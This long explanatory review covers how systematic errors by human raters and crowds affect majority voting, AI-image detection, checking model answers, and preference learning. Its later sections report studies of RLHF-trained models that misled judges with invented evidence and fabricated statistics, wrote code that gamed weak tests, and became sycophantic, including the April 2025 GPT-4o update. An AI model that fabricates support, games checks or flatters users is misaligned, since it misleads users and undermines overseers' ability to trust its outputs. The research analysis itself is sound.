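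Weighting answers by confidence often favours the wrong side on items that mislead most people, because people tend to be more confident when they give the answer most others would give. On the 13 questions that most of Koriat's students got wrong, giving each answer the weight ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the stated confidence, would reduce the right answers' share of the total from 23% to about 18%.

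Confidence can still help if it comes from knowledge that settles the question. Someone who remembers that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania may have good reason to feel certain, but someone judging a portrait may feel just as certain only because it looks convincing.

### Overriding the majority among AI models

The same problem arises when developers combine answers from language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) adapted the surprisingly popular method by replacing each prediction with a statistic on how often one model gives an answer when another model gives its own. They proved that, in their setting, the right answer's expected lead is no greater than under majority voting. They attribute this to models sharing less systematic bias than human crowds, which leaves the method less to correct. But their statistics are averages over many questions,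 so they don't show whether a particular question is misleading, which a person who knows the answer might recognize.

Models share errors on some tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. On mathematics problems, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that consensus between different models could do much better than one model's most common answer. It raised accuracy on one contest from 36.7% to 56.7%, but shared errors still limited accuracy.

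Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured what happens when a second opinion replaces the majority's answer. They gave 150 competition-mathematics questions to three small open models and took the most common of 16 answers from each model. This majority was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared anywhere among the 16 in only 43% of cases. Even a perfect rule for choosing among the existing answers would therefore have left more than half of the errors in place. (With only two possible answers, as in "real" or "fake", somebody in a large crowd will nearly always give the right one, and the difficulty is to recognise it.)

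The researchers therefore also collected eight new answers to each question, from more reasoning by the same model, from programs that the model wrote and the researchers ran, or from another model. They replaced the majority's answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one, then counted how many wrong majority answers this corrected and how many correct ones it made wrong.

| Source of the new answers | Agreement required | Wrong votes rescued, per 100 cases | Right votes lost, per 100 cases |
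|---|---|---|---|
| Executed programs | 5 of 8 | 2.81 | 0.67 |
| Executed programs | 6 of 8 | 2.59 | 0 |
| More accurate model | 5 of 8 | 9.04 | about 0.4 |
| More accurate model | 8 of 8 | 0.52 | about 0.2 |

With programs, the looser rule overturned about one correct majority vote for every four wrong ones it corrected. Requiring six programs to agree avoided overturning correct votes and kept most of the corrections. But even the looser rule corrected only about one in eight of the wrong majorities, and requiring unanimity left so few overrides that their reliability is hard to judge.

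More reasoning by the same model changed the majority's answer in only about 1% of cases, even when five matching new answers were enough to change it. When the majority was wrong, the new answers usually disagreed with one another (60%) or repeated the mistake (31%). Under the two looser rules, asking a less accurate model overturned more right answers than it corrected wrong ones, although the difference was small enough to be chance.

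The more accurate model corrected the most wrong majority votes, but using it alone worked at least as well. The weakest model's majority was right 69.6% of the time. Letting the strongest model override it raised this to 83.6%, but a majority vote over 16 of the strongest model's own answers was right 84.2% of the time, and a vote over eight was right 84.0% of the time. A developer who knows which model is better can use that one, but finding out requires questions with known answers.

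## Do more time, training or expertise help?

Developers can try to improve the answers themselves instead of changing how they combine them. They can give judges more time to look at an item, time to research it, or training beforehand. Extra time should reduce careless mistakes, but a judge who misreads a cue may still misread it after a longer look.

### Looking longer

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, varied how long people could look at each image. Their online quiz mixed 149 photographs with 450 images generated by the AI diffusion models Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. After a participant's first five images, the site chose at random whether to show each new one for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or for as long as the participant liked.

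After one second, people correctly identified 72% of both the generated images and the photographs. After five seconds, both figures were 77%. Accuracy on photographs then levelled off, but accuracy on generated images rose to 80% after 10 seconds and 82% after 20. People got better at telling the two apart, with d′, a measure of that ability, rising from about 1.2 to about 1.7. A greater readiness to answer "generated" can't alone explain the improvement, because it would have lowered their score on photographs.

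Some images misled most people only at a glance. Viewers recognised one generated image as generated 27% of the time after one second and 70% after 20 seconds. At those rates, a majority of 11 independent viewers would be right about 5% of the time after one second and 92% after 20 seconds. With a longer look, adding judges can therefore improve accuracy on an item where it would otherwise reduce it.

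It is less clear how common such images are. Kamali and colleagues report that people identified 43% of the generated images with accuracy "below random chance" after one second, but only 17% after 20 seconds. Elsewhere they say that people misclassified the same images at rates consistent with guessing, which is more plausible. If 43% of the images had scored under half, people would have needed to recognise the rest about 89% of the time after one second to average 72%, even though the analysis had already excluded every image with an overall accuracy above 90%.

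Extra time helped most with objects that couldn't work as shown, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Accuracy on images with these flaws improved by 18% when participants had unlimited time instead of one second, compared with 11% for images with distorted bodies or an artificial style. When participants explained their answers, they mentioned anatomy about three times as often as faulty objects, so they may have needed the extra time to look beyond the people in the picture.

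A slack guitar string is strong evidence of a fake once someone notices it. A longer look at a face that is merely well proportioned may change nothing, because the face contains no such flaw. The experiment doesn't settle this, because its participants were above chance on average even after one second.

### When people choose their own pace

Evidence from untimed tests is harder to interpret. Pavão's participants took an average of 7.3 seconds per image, and their slower answers were more often right. Pavão concludes that people must inspect images carefully to beat chance, and notes that the response-time curves for right and wrong answers cross at about 15 seconds. But if both curves enclose the same area, as density curves normally do, accuracy at the crossing point equals the overall average of 54%, so faster answers could still be better than chance.

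The larger problem is that participants chose how long to take, so their response times don't show what would happen if a developer made raters look for longer. People may hesitate over hard images that they would also have got wrong quickly, which would make extra time look harmful. Gray and colleagues mention an earlier study of deepfake videos in which slower answers were less often right. In Pavão's test, by contrast, participants who scored above 60% took markedly longer over the whole test, perhaps because careful people are both slower and more accurate.

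There is little sign that slower judges do better on the faces that people label the wrong way round. Gray and colleagues' untrained controls from the volunteer database typically took 2.3 seconds to judge a single face, while those recruited online took 1.6 seconds, yet both groups had a d′ of nearly −0.5. Within each group, response time was not significantly related to sensitivity. In the forced-choice task, slower people from the volunteer database did somewhat better (r = 0.31), but slower people recruited online did not.

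### Researching longer

Doing research can give a judge evidence that the item itself doesn't contain. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether this helps people check a language model's answers. They gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 questions each over several weeks, every question with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation to or from Lojban, a constructed language.

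For each question, participants first used a slider to say how likely each answer was. They then saw an answer written by GPT-4, which they were told was correct most of the time but not always. Half the participants also saw six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Everyone gave a second estimate, researched the original question online for about 20 minutes without using generative AI, and gave a final estimate.

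GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so someone who accepted every answer without any research would have scored 75%. Participants each spent some 16 hours on research, about 20 minutes a question, and did no better. Their final answers were right on 74% of the questions without the guidance and 73% with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The research did improve participants' beliefs on average. In the group without guidance, the odds of a correct answer about doubled between the second estimate and the final one. But people who set out to check GPT-4's answers became more confident in them even on the 12 questions it got wrong, though the increase was smaller on those. GPT-4 was right three times out of four, so trusting it more usually meant becoming more confident in the correct answer.

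Participants' explanations suggest this happened because many became more confident when they found nothing that contradicted the model. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

A fruitless search should reassure a judge more if it was more likely to expose a mistake. Suppose a judge is 75% sure of an answer, searches for 20 minutes and finds nothing against it. If such a search exposes 80% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, the judge should now be 94% sure. If it exposes only 20% of wrong answers, the judge should be 79% sure. Even an unbiased judge would therefore become a little more confident in some wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. This is plausible, but every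 participant saw the model's answer before researching, so the experiment can't show how they would have researched without it.

Much of the guidance that might have made the search more effective was poor. Subject experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer. Of the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, they thought 55% would. Participants with guidance became just as confident in wrong answers as those without it, but their confidence in right answers rose less, so the guidance evidently made people more cautious without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

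### Talking to the model for longer

In an influential 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts, they did not find that longer conversations went with higher accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. On QuALITY, which asks about long stories that participants didn't have time to finish, conversation length was not significantly related to accuracy.

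Recchia and colleagues suggest that on MMLU people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. In an invented example, a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the other 60, and so scores about 55. The model gets 65% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 40 and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, the pair score 79 without the person catching any of the model's mistakes.

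The transcripts can't prove this, because long conversations may be a sign of hard questions, as slow answers may be in an untimed test. But Recchia and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which 192 people talked to GPT-3.5 about difficult questions, so that few would already know the answers. The people scored 69%, significantly worse than the 75% the model scored alone. Participants who also saw the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, which wasn't reliably different from the model's score.

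These results are limited because they come from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, lay judges working on specialist subjects, and simple procedures with no extended debate. A current model would make fewer mistakes on the same questions, but the remaining ones might be harder for a lay person to find. Experts could do better, as could lay people whose research is more likely to expose a mistake.

### Training people on faces

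Training has helped more than extra time. Gray and colleagues gave new groups of super-recognisers and online controls about five minutes of training. Participants first saw six generated faces with notes pointing out visible flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten faces, learning after each one whether they were right, and looked at the flawed examples again.

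*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) tested similar advice on 184 people. Everyone judged 16 faces, half of them generated. A randomly chosen group then learned to examine a face region by region and look for flaws, while the others could take a break. Everyone then judged another 16 faces. The table compares the groups who received training. Gray and colleagues tested different people with and without training, whereas Rehman and colleagues tested the same people before and after it. The d′ values for Rehman and colleagues are approximate and come from pooled shares.

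| Judges and generated faces | Fakes caught, untrained | Fakes caught, trained | d′, untrained | d′, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online controls, StyleGAN3 (Gray and colleagues) | 31% | 51% | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers, StyleGAN3 (Gray and colleagues) | 41% | 64% | +0.02 | +0.74 |
| Volunteers, StyleGAN2 (Rehman and colleagues) | 25% | 63% | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Volunteers, diffusion model (Rehman and colleagues) | 89% | 95% | +2.0 | +2.0 |

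In Gray and colleagues' experiment, training improved sensitivity by a similar amount in super-recognisers and controls, but the controls had started so far below chance that they only reached it. Results were similar in the forced-choice task, where controls were right 42% of the time without training and 48% with it, while super-recognisers were right 54% and 64% of the time. Training also removed both groups' bias towards answering "real", which is why the share of fakes they caught rose so much.

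Rehman and colleagues' results show why accuracy on real faces matters too. After training, people accepted only 63% of real faces as real, down from 78%, while the group that had the break stayed at 78%. Despite these extra false alarms, sensitivity improved for the StyleGAN2 faces, but not for the diffusion faces. People caught a few more diffusion faces only because they had become more suspicious of every face. Each half of the test contained just four generated faces of each kind, so the exact figures could easily differ with other faces.

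Training may also make extra time more useful. Gray and colleagues' trained controls took about 3.0 seconds to judge a single face, nearly twice as long as untrained controls. Those who took longer were now more sensitive (r = 0.32), possibly because they had learned what to look for. But this relationship didn't appear among trained super-recognisers, or among trained controls in the forced-choice task.

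### Teaching people which way a cue points

Looking for flaws gives people a new cue but doesn't correct the old one. Miller and colleagues, including Dawel, found that people could see how generated faces differed from real ones but misread some of the differences. *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method that uses the cues people already notice.

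In the procedure Yildirim (2026) describes in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, 45 participants first tried to tell real faces from generated ones. Then, in six blocks of 96 trials, they rated faces labelled as real or generated on qualities such as symmetry or attractiveness. The researchers never told them how these qualities differed between the two groups. On average, they rated the generated faces as more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive, and the real ones as more expressive, distinctive and memorable. Finally, participants judged new faces without labels.

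All 45 participants improved, and their average accuracy nearly doubled. If this figure covers real faces as well as generated ones, they must have started at or below chance, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The best participants were nearly perfect. Their confidence matched their accuracy only after training, as we'd expect if they had learned to read the cues correctly rather than just to say "generated" more often.

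A control study in which people took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the explanation, but it didn't show whether the ratings were necessary. To find out, researchers would need to compare people who rated the labelled faces with people who only saw them. The labels are probably essential, because they show people which answer each quality suggests.

Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman (2024) combined labels with explicit advice in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*. Participants learned which visual features distinguish real faces from generated ones, then practised on examples. Across four experiments with 661 people, untrained participants scored below chance and trained participants scored above it. But Gray and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment in which people who saw labelled fakes, or read advice about typical flaws, did not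 do significantly better than people with no training. Seeing only fakes may not be enough, because judges also need to see real faces to learn how the two differ.

### Do the gains last and carry over?

The best evidence that gains last comes from two experiments by Seabrooke and colleagues, in which participants still scored above chance when retested after 20 days. Gray and colleagues did no follow-up. In the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, Dawel lists making the benefits last as work in progress.

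Whether training carries over to other generators is more doubtful. All the clear improvements so far are on StyleGAN faces, and Dawel says her team doesn't yet know whether its improvement extends to faces from other generators. Rehman and colleagues' advice covered flaws from both GANs and diffusion models but improved sensitivity only for the GAN faces. The diffusion faces were already easy to recognise, so there was less room to improve.

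Advice about flaws in AI-generated faces goes out of date quickly. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* points out that a software update or a different prompt can remove them. People who want to deceive others can also discard any picture with an obvious flaw. Dawel and colleagues expect general qualities to remain useful cues for longer, because generators tend to produce typical faces.

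I think this is plausible for a generator left to its defaults, but people can steer generators away from typical faces. Kamali and colleagues used an add-on for Stable Diffusion that introduced wrinkles and other realistic imperfections. Someone could also generate a hundred faces and pick the most distinctive. If generated faces became less typical than real ones, judges trained to distrust typical faces would fall below chance again. They might also be more confident than before, because they would remember doing well in training. These judges would also mistake photographs of unusually symmetrical and attractive people for generated faces.

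### Which experts do better?

Professional experience often makes little difference to whether people recognise generated content. Besides the language instructors who recognised only 28% of machine translations, Ramos's review includes 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons who correctly identified who had written full-length papers in their field 54% of the time. Twenty-one security professionals correctly judged 57% of phishing-related items, and 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell a model's answers to newspaper readers' questions from an expert's. In Högemann and colleagues' study of images, neither media work nor experience with image editing or AI tools had a significant effect.

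Some other professionals did very well. Two people who assess applications to a physical therapy programme recognised generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, and two expert poets both picked out the AI poem. But 17 members of a medical school's admissions committee, who also read personal statements as part of their work, were right only 56% of the time. So the job alone can't explain the high scores. One set of generated statements may have been easier to recognise than the other, or the two successful raters may have been unusual, but two raters are too few to tell.

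Experts in a subject may also be misled by a document's quality, which they are used to judging. Ramos notes that in several studies evaluators rated generated documents as better than human ones. A surgeon who takes a clear, well-organised paper as the work of an experienced colleague would then make the same kind of mistake as someone who takes good proportions as a sign of a real face. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and most of the professionals scored near chance, not reliably below it.

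Experience with the generator's output seems more useful than knowledge of the subject. The people on Russell and colleagues' near-perfect panel often used language models for writing, while people who seldom did were close to guessing. The super-recognisers were exceptionally good with real faces but reached only chance accuracy on StyleGAN3 faces until Gray and colleagues showed them what to look for.

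Expertise should matter more when judges check whether an answer is true, because a surgeon who knows the right treatment doesn't have to judge whether a model's explanation sounds convincing. Recchia and colleagues found no significant effect of medical, legal or constructed-language experience, but this was a weak test. They used each person's score across all four subjects, and legal experience can't help with surgery or Lojban.

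### What corrects a misread cue

Extra time can't replace training for people who misread a cue, because it can make their mistaken impressions more consistent. Suppose a judge has a d′ of −0.5, and half the variance in their impressions is noise from looking too briefly. A longer look that removed all this noise would move d′ to about −0.7, and accuracy on a balanced test with a neutral criterion would fall from 40% to 36%. If labelled examples then taught the judge to read the cue the other way, d′ would be about +0.7 and accuracy 64%.

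Looking longer or doing research can correct a judge's error only if the judge finds evidence that outweighs the misleading cue. In Kamali and colleagues' study, viewers sometimes found an impossible object, which was enough to reverse the majority's answer. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants rarely found the fact that would have exposed a wrong answer, and what they did find made them more confident in it. Before paying for more time, a developer could ask experts how often a typical judge would find decisive evidence in the time allowed.

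If raters are below chance on a class of generated items, practice with labelled examples from the current generator is a better first step. The examples should include real items, and the developer should test the raters afterwards on new items of both kinds. Otherwise, raters who catch more fakes could just be calling more items fake. The test also shows whether the raters can now tell real items from fakes or have only stopped being consistently wrong. Gray and colleagues' trained controls caught 51% of the fakes, up from 31%, but their d′ was about zero, so they still had almost no ability to tell which faces were real.

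## What does a model learn from people who are systematically wrong?

A developer can usually make up for raters' random mistakes by collecting more comparisons. But if the raters share a bias, more comparisons teach the model that bias more precisely, and further training then favours whatever the raters overrate.

### How choices become rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference learning, trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The usual formula for the reward model comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives every answer a reward, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

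P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

### Random mistakes

Suppose a rater would choose A with probability P, but on a share *e* of comparisons accidentally records the opposite choice. The record shows a win for A if the rater meant A and didn't slip, or meant B and did:

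(1 − *e*)P + *e*(1 − P) = (1 − 2*e*)P + *e*

With slips on 20% of comparisons, a 90% preference shrinks to 74% and a 60% preference to 56%. Both stay above half, as they do whenever *e* is below one half. If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards also rank the answers by how often they win, and the slips don't change that ranking. (If *e* is above one half, the ranking reverses.)

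Slips do shrink the differences between rewards. A preference of 74% corresponds to a lead of about 1.0, whereas 90% corresponds to 2.2. The developer also needs more comparisons, because every preference is closer to an even split. The number grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)², which is 2.8 for slips on 20% of comparisons and 25 for slips on 40%.

Image classifiers trained on large datasets can tolerate a lot of random error in the labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11% of the labels were then right, compared with 10% for guessing, yet the best network still recognised 91% of new digits. The networks needed more correct labels as the proportion of random ones rose. To reach 90%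 accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled images when random labels outnumbered them ten to one, and about 10,000 when the ratio was fifty to one.

Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favoured a particular wrong digit. Accuracy hardly changed until that wrong label was nearly as common as the right one, and then it fell. They didn't test what happens when the wrong label is more common than the right one, but a network that learns to predict the most common label would give the wrong answer in that case.

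These results give little reassurance about raters who are systematically wrong. In the experiments, a wrong label could depend on which digit an image showed but on nothing else about the image. But raters who misread a cue make their mistakes mostly on the items that have it, and the wrong label may well be the most common one on those items.

### Mistakes that lean the same way

Suppose instead that raters never slip, but overrate some answers. Each answer has a true quality *q*, which raters overrate by a bias *b*, so they choose as if its reward were *q* + *b*. In the next table, answer A has a quality of 2 and answer B has a quality of 1. In the last row, B is confidently written and raters overrate it by 1.5.

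| Raters | Prefer the better answer |
|---|---|
| No bias, no slips | 73% |
| No bias, slips on 20% of comparisons | 64% |
| Biased towards the worse answer, no slips | 38% |

With unlimited data, the reward model in the last row learns *q* + *b* exactly, apart from a constant added to every reward. No one can tell from the comparisons how much of a reward is bias, because unbiased raters would make the same choices if the true quality were *q* + *b*. A bigger reward model, or more raters with the same bias, would only estimate *q* + *b* more precisely. But a bias that is the same for every answer does no harm, because it cancels when raters compare two answers.

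Many of the mistakes in earlier sections follow simple rules, such as treating informal writing as a sign of a human author. A reward model can learn such a rule as easily as it learns a real sign of quality. With limited data, it might fail to learn a bias that follows no simple pattern.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI looked for mistakes that raters had missed in ChatGPT's training data (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They had a model write critiques of answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When a critique reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and marked it down substantially in 24% of these cases. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened in 6% of cases.

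This suggests that second raters tend to miss the same problems as first raters, but the comparison is loose because the 24% covers only answers that the critic objected to. If the critic objected to one answer in four, the two methods would have found about the same number of problems. The critic also sometimes invented problems, which could mislead the reviewer. McAleese and colleagues warned that critics might remove some human biases but introduce new consistent ones.

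### When raters reward agreement

One closely studied bias is a preference for answers that agree with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define it more narrowly as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. They ask when a reward model will score such agreement higher than a correction.

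Their answer depends on comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. If P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in a pair, the log-odds of that preference are ln(P / (1 − P)). If the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average of these log-odds across pairs is positive.

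A reward model can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs, because a few strong preferences can outweigh a widespread mild bias. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, perhaps because that answer is dangerous. In log-odds, the nine pairs contribute +0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.6, so the average is slightly negative and the reward model favours correction.

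### What optimisation adds

A rare mistake by raters can become a common mistake by the model. In an invented example, 2% of a model's answers are wrong but persuasive, and the other 98% are right but vary in quality. Raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer to any right one, but always choose the better of two right answers. They err only when comparing a persuasive wrong answer with a right one, which happens in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4%, of random pairs.

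A developer who tested these raters on random pairs would find them 96% accurate. Suppose the reward model learns their preferences perfectly, and the developer uses it to pick the top-rated of *n* answers to each question. It picks a wrong answer if any of the *n* is wrong but persuasive, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^*n*. The last column of the table assumes that the values of right answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that a wrong answer is worth −1.

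| Answers to choose from | Wrong answer returned | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.66 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.41 |
| 100 | 87% | −0.74 |

Choosing from four answers is better than taking the first one, because the gain in quality among right answers outweighs the extra wrong ones. Choosing from more than four makes the results worse. The raters' approval keeps rising anyway, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop.

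Random slips on 4% of comparisons would not have this effect. With enough data, the reward model would rank the wrong answers last, and its top-ranked answer out of 100 would almost never be wrong. Two groups of raters can therefore be equally accurate on random pairs and still produce very different models.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. Shapira and colleagues analyse the ideal result of such training, which multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If persuasive wrong answers have a reward one point higher than all other answers, their share rises from 2% to 5% when β is 1, to 29% when β is 3 and to 75% when β is 5.

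In this idealised setting, training amplifies errors the model already makes but doesn't create new ones. If the original model never gave a wrong answer to a question, training would have nothing to amplify, however strongly raters preferred wrong answers. A model that always answers a question correctly is therefore safer from its raters' misconceptions on that question than one that answers correctly only most of the time.

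The direction of the change can also depend on the strength of the training. Suppose all corrections have a reward of 0. Nine in ten sycophantic answers are clumsy and have a reward of −1, but one in ten is charming and has a reward of 3. Sycophantic answers have a lower average reward than corrections, and gentle training (β = 0.25) reduces the odds of one by about 9%. Stronger training (β = 1) more than doubles the odds, because it makes the charming answers much more likely. A developer who checked the model early could see sycophancy falling and conclude that more of the same training was safe.

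### Models that became better at convincing people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known answers and compared people's judgments of each model before and after training.

In the reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its answer. Thirty-five judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage but had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

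The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One used a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers to their own prompts. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check programs. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

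After training, judges approved more of the models' answers in all three cases, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment. The table shows how often judges approved wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and how often judges were wrong overall.

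| Training signal | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All judgments wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments (reading) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| General preferences (reading) | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Two simplest tests (programming) | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, judges' accuracy fell from 57% to about 42%, which is below chance on the whole test. Wen and colleagues counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection, so some of these errors were right answers that judges merely doubted. But doubt can't explain the rise in approval of wrong answers, because judges had to be more than 50% confident in an answer to approve it.

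Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors either. Judges used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. Nor did a few gullible people produce the result, since most judges got worse, from 71% in the first case to 90% in the third.

The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. In one case it made up statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so judges had to rely on their own tests. Its wrong programs often passed all of those tests. One passed every test a judge wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed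 58% of the benchmark's tests and was easier to recognize as wrong.

The experiment is a limited guide to current assistants because it used small models that are old by late 2026, and because nobody can read a 5,000-token passage carefully in three minutes. The list of training inputs for the reading task includes the question and the possible answers, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the model was arguing about texts it couldn't see, and inventing evidence was one of the few ways it could earn a higher reward. This objection doesn't apply to the programming task, where the model had the full problem and judges could run the code.

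### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

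OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and also changed memory and training data. The company thought these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so the episode is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would be.

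It is better evidence about testing. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between versions and how much they used it. The results were good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead because users seemed to like it.

Users' ratings were part of both the training signal and the test. If users overrate agreement, a model trained on their ratings will become more agreeable and score better on a test based on those ratings. The expert testers' unease mattered because it came from a different kind of judgment. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block releases over such concerns even when user tests look good. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the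 company also promised to change its training techniques and the model's standing instructions.

A thumbs-up may accurately record that someone liked an answer. It becomes an error when the developer uses it to measure whether the answer was true or good for the user, who may not be able to tell.

### How often reward models favour agreement

The April update involved one company's model. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models for the same leaning. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, either by suggesting a wrong answer or by challenging the model's first reply with "Are you sure?". For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave the sycophantic answers a higher average score than the corrections.

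The researchers then had a model answer each question several times and kept the answer with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less common on the others. So the same procedure can teach a model to flatter users on some questions and correct them on others.

These results don't show that raters caused the leaning in every case, since a reward model may favour a wrong answer because it can't identify the right one. But Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work by Mrinank Sharma and others, which found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities.

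Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias should be stronger when people judge answers to their own prompts. Someone with a misconception will tend to ask questions that contain it and then prefer answers that share it, while an independent rater may not have the same misconception. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this, but if they are right, thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users and votes on Chatbot Arena would be riskier training data than comparisons by raters who judge answers to other people's prompts.

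### Training on outcomes that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can avoid human judgment by rewarding an outcome that a program can check, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests. Wen and colleagues also tried this, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for writing code that passed all the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem. People then judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions.

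The models became more accurate, and judges' approval of wrong answers rose much less than after the other training. Judges were also better calibrated on the programs. On the reading task, however, they often chose "I'm not sure", because the training had rewarded the right choice but had done nothing to improve the argument for it. Training with a checkable reward can therefore improve answers without making them easier for people to evaluate.

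The programming results also depended on which of a program's tests counted toward the training reward. When only the two simplest tests counted, the model learned to write code that looked right to people. When all of them counted, it learned to write code that was right more often. Shapira and colleagues call a biased reward in such a setting a failure of specification, because a correct checker would distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. That failure is usually easier to repair than a bias in people, since the developer can add another test.

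In many uses of a chatbot, no program can check the response, for example to tell whether advice to a grieving person was kind or which of two essays is more interesting. Developers who use human judgment for these tasks and automatically checked rewards for others will therefore still train on the raters' biases in the tasks where those biases are hardest to find.

### Penalising a known bias

If the developer knows what raters overrate, one possible repair is to subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. For a question that contains a false belief, the developer averages e^(β × reward) over the original model's sycophantic answers and does the same for its corrections. If the first average is larger, the reward of every sycophantic answer should fall by

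(1/β) × ln(first average ÷ second average)

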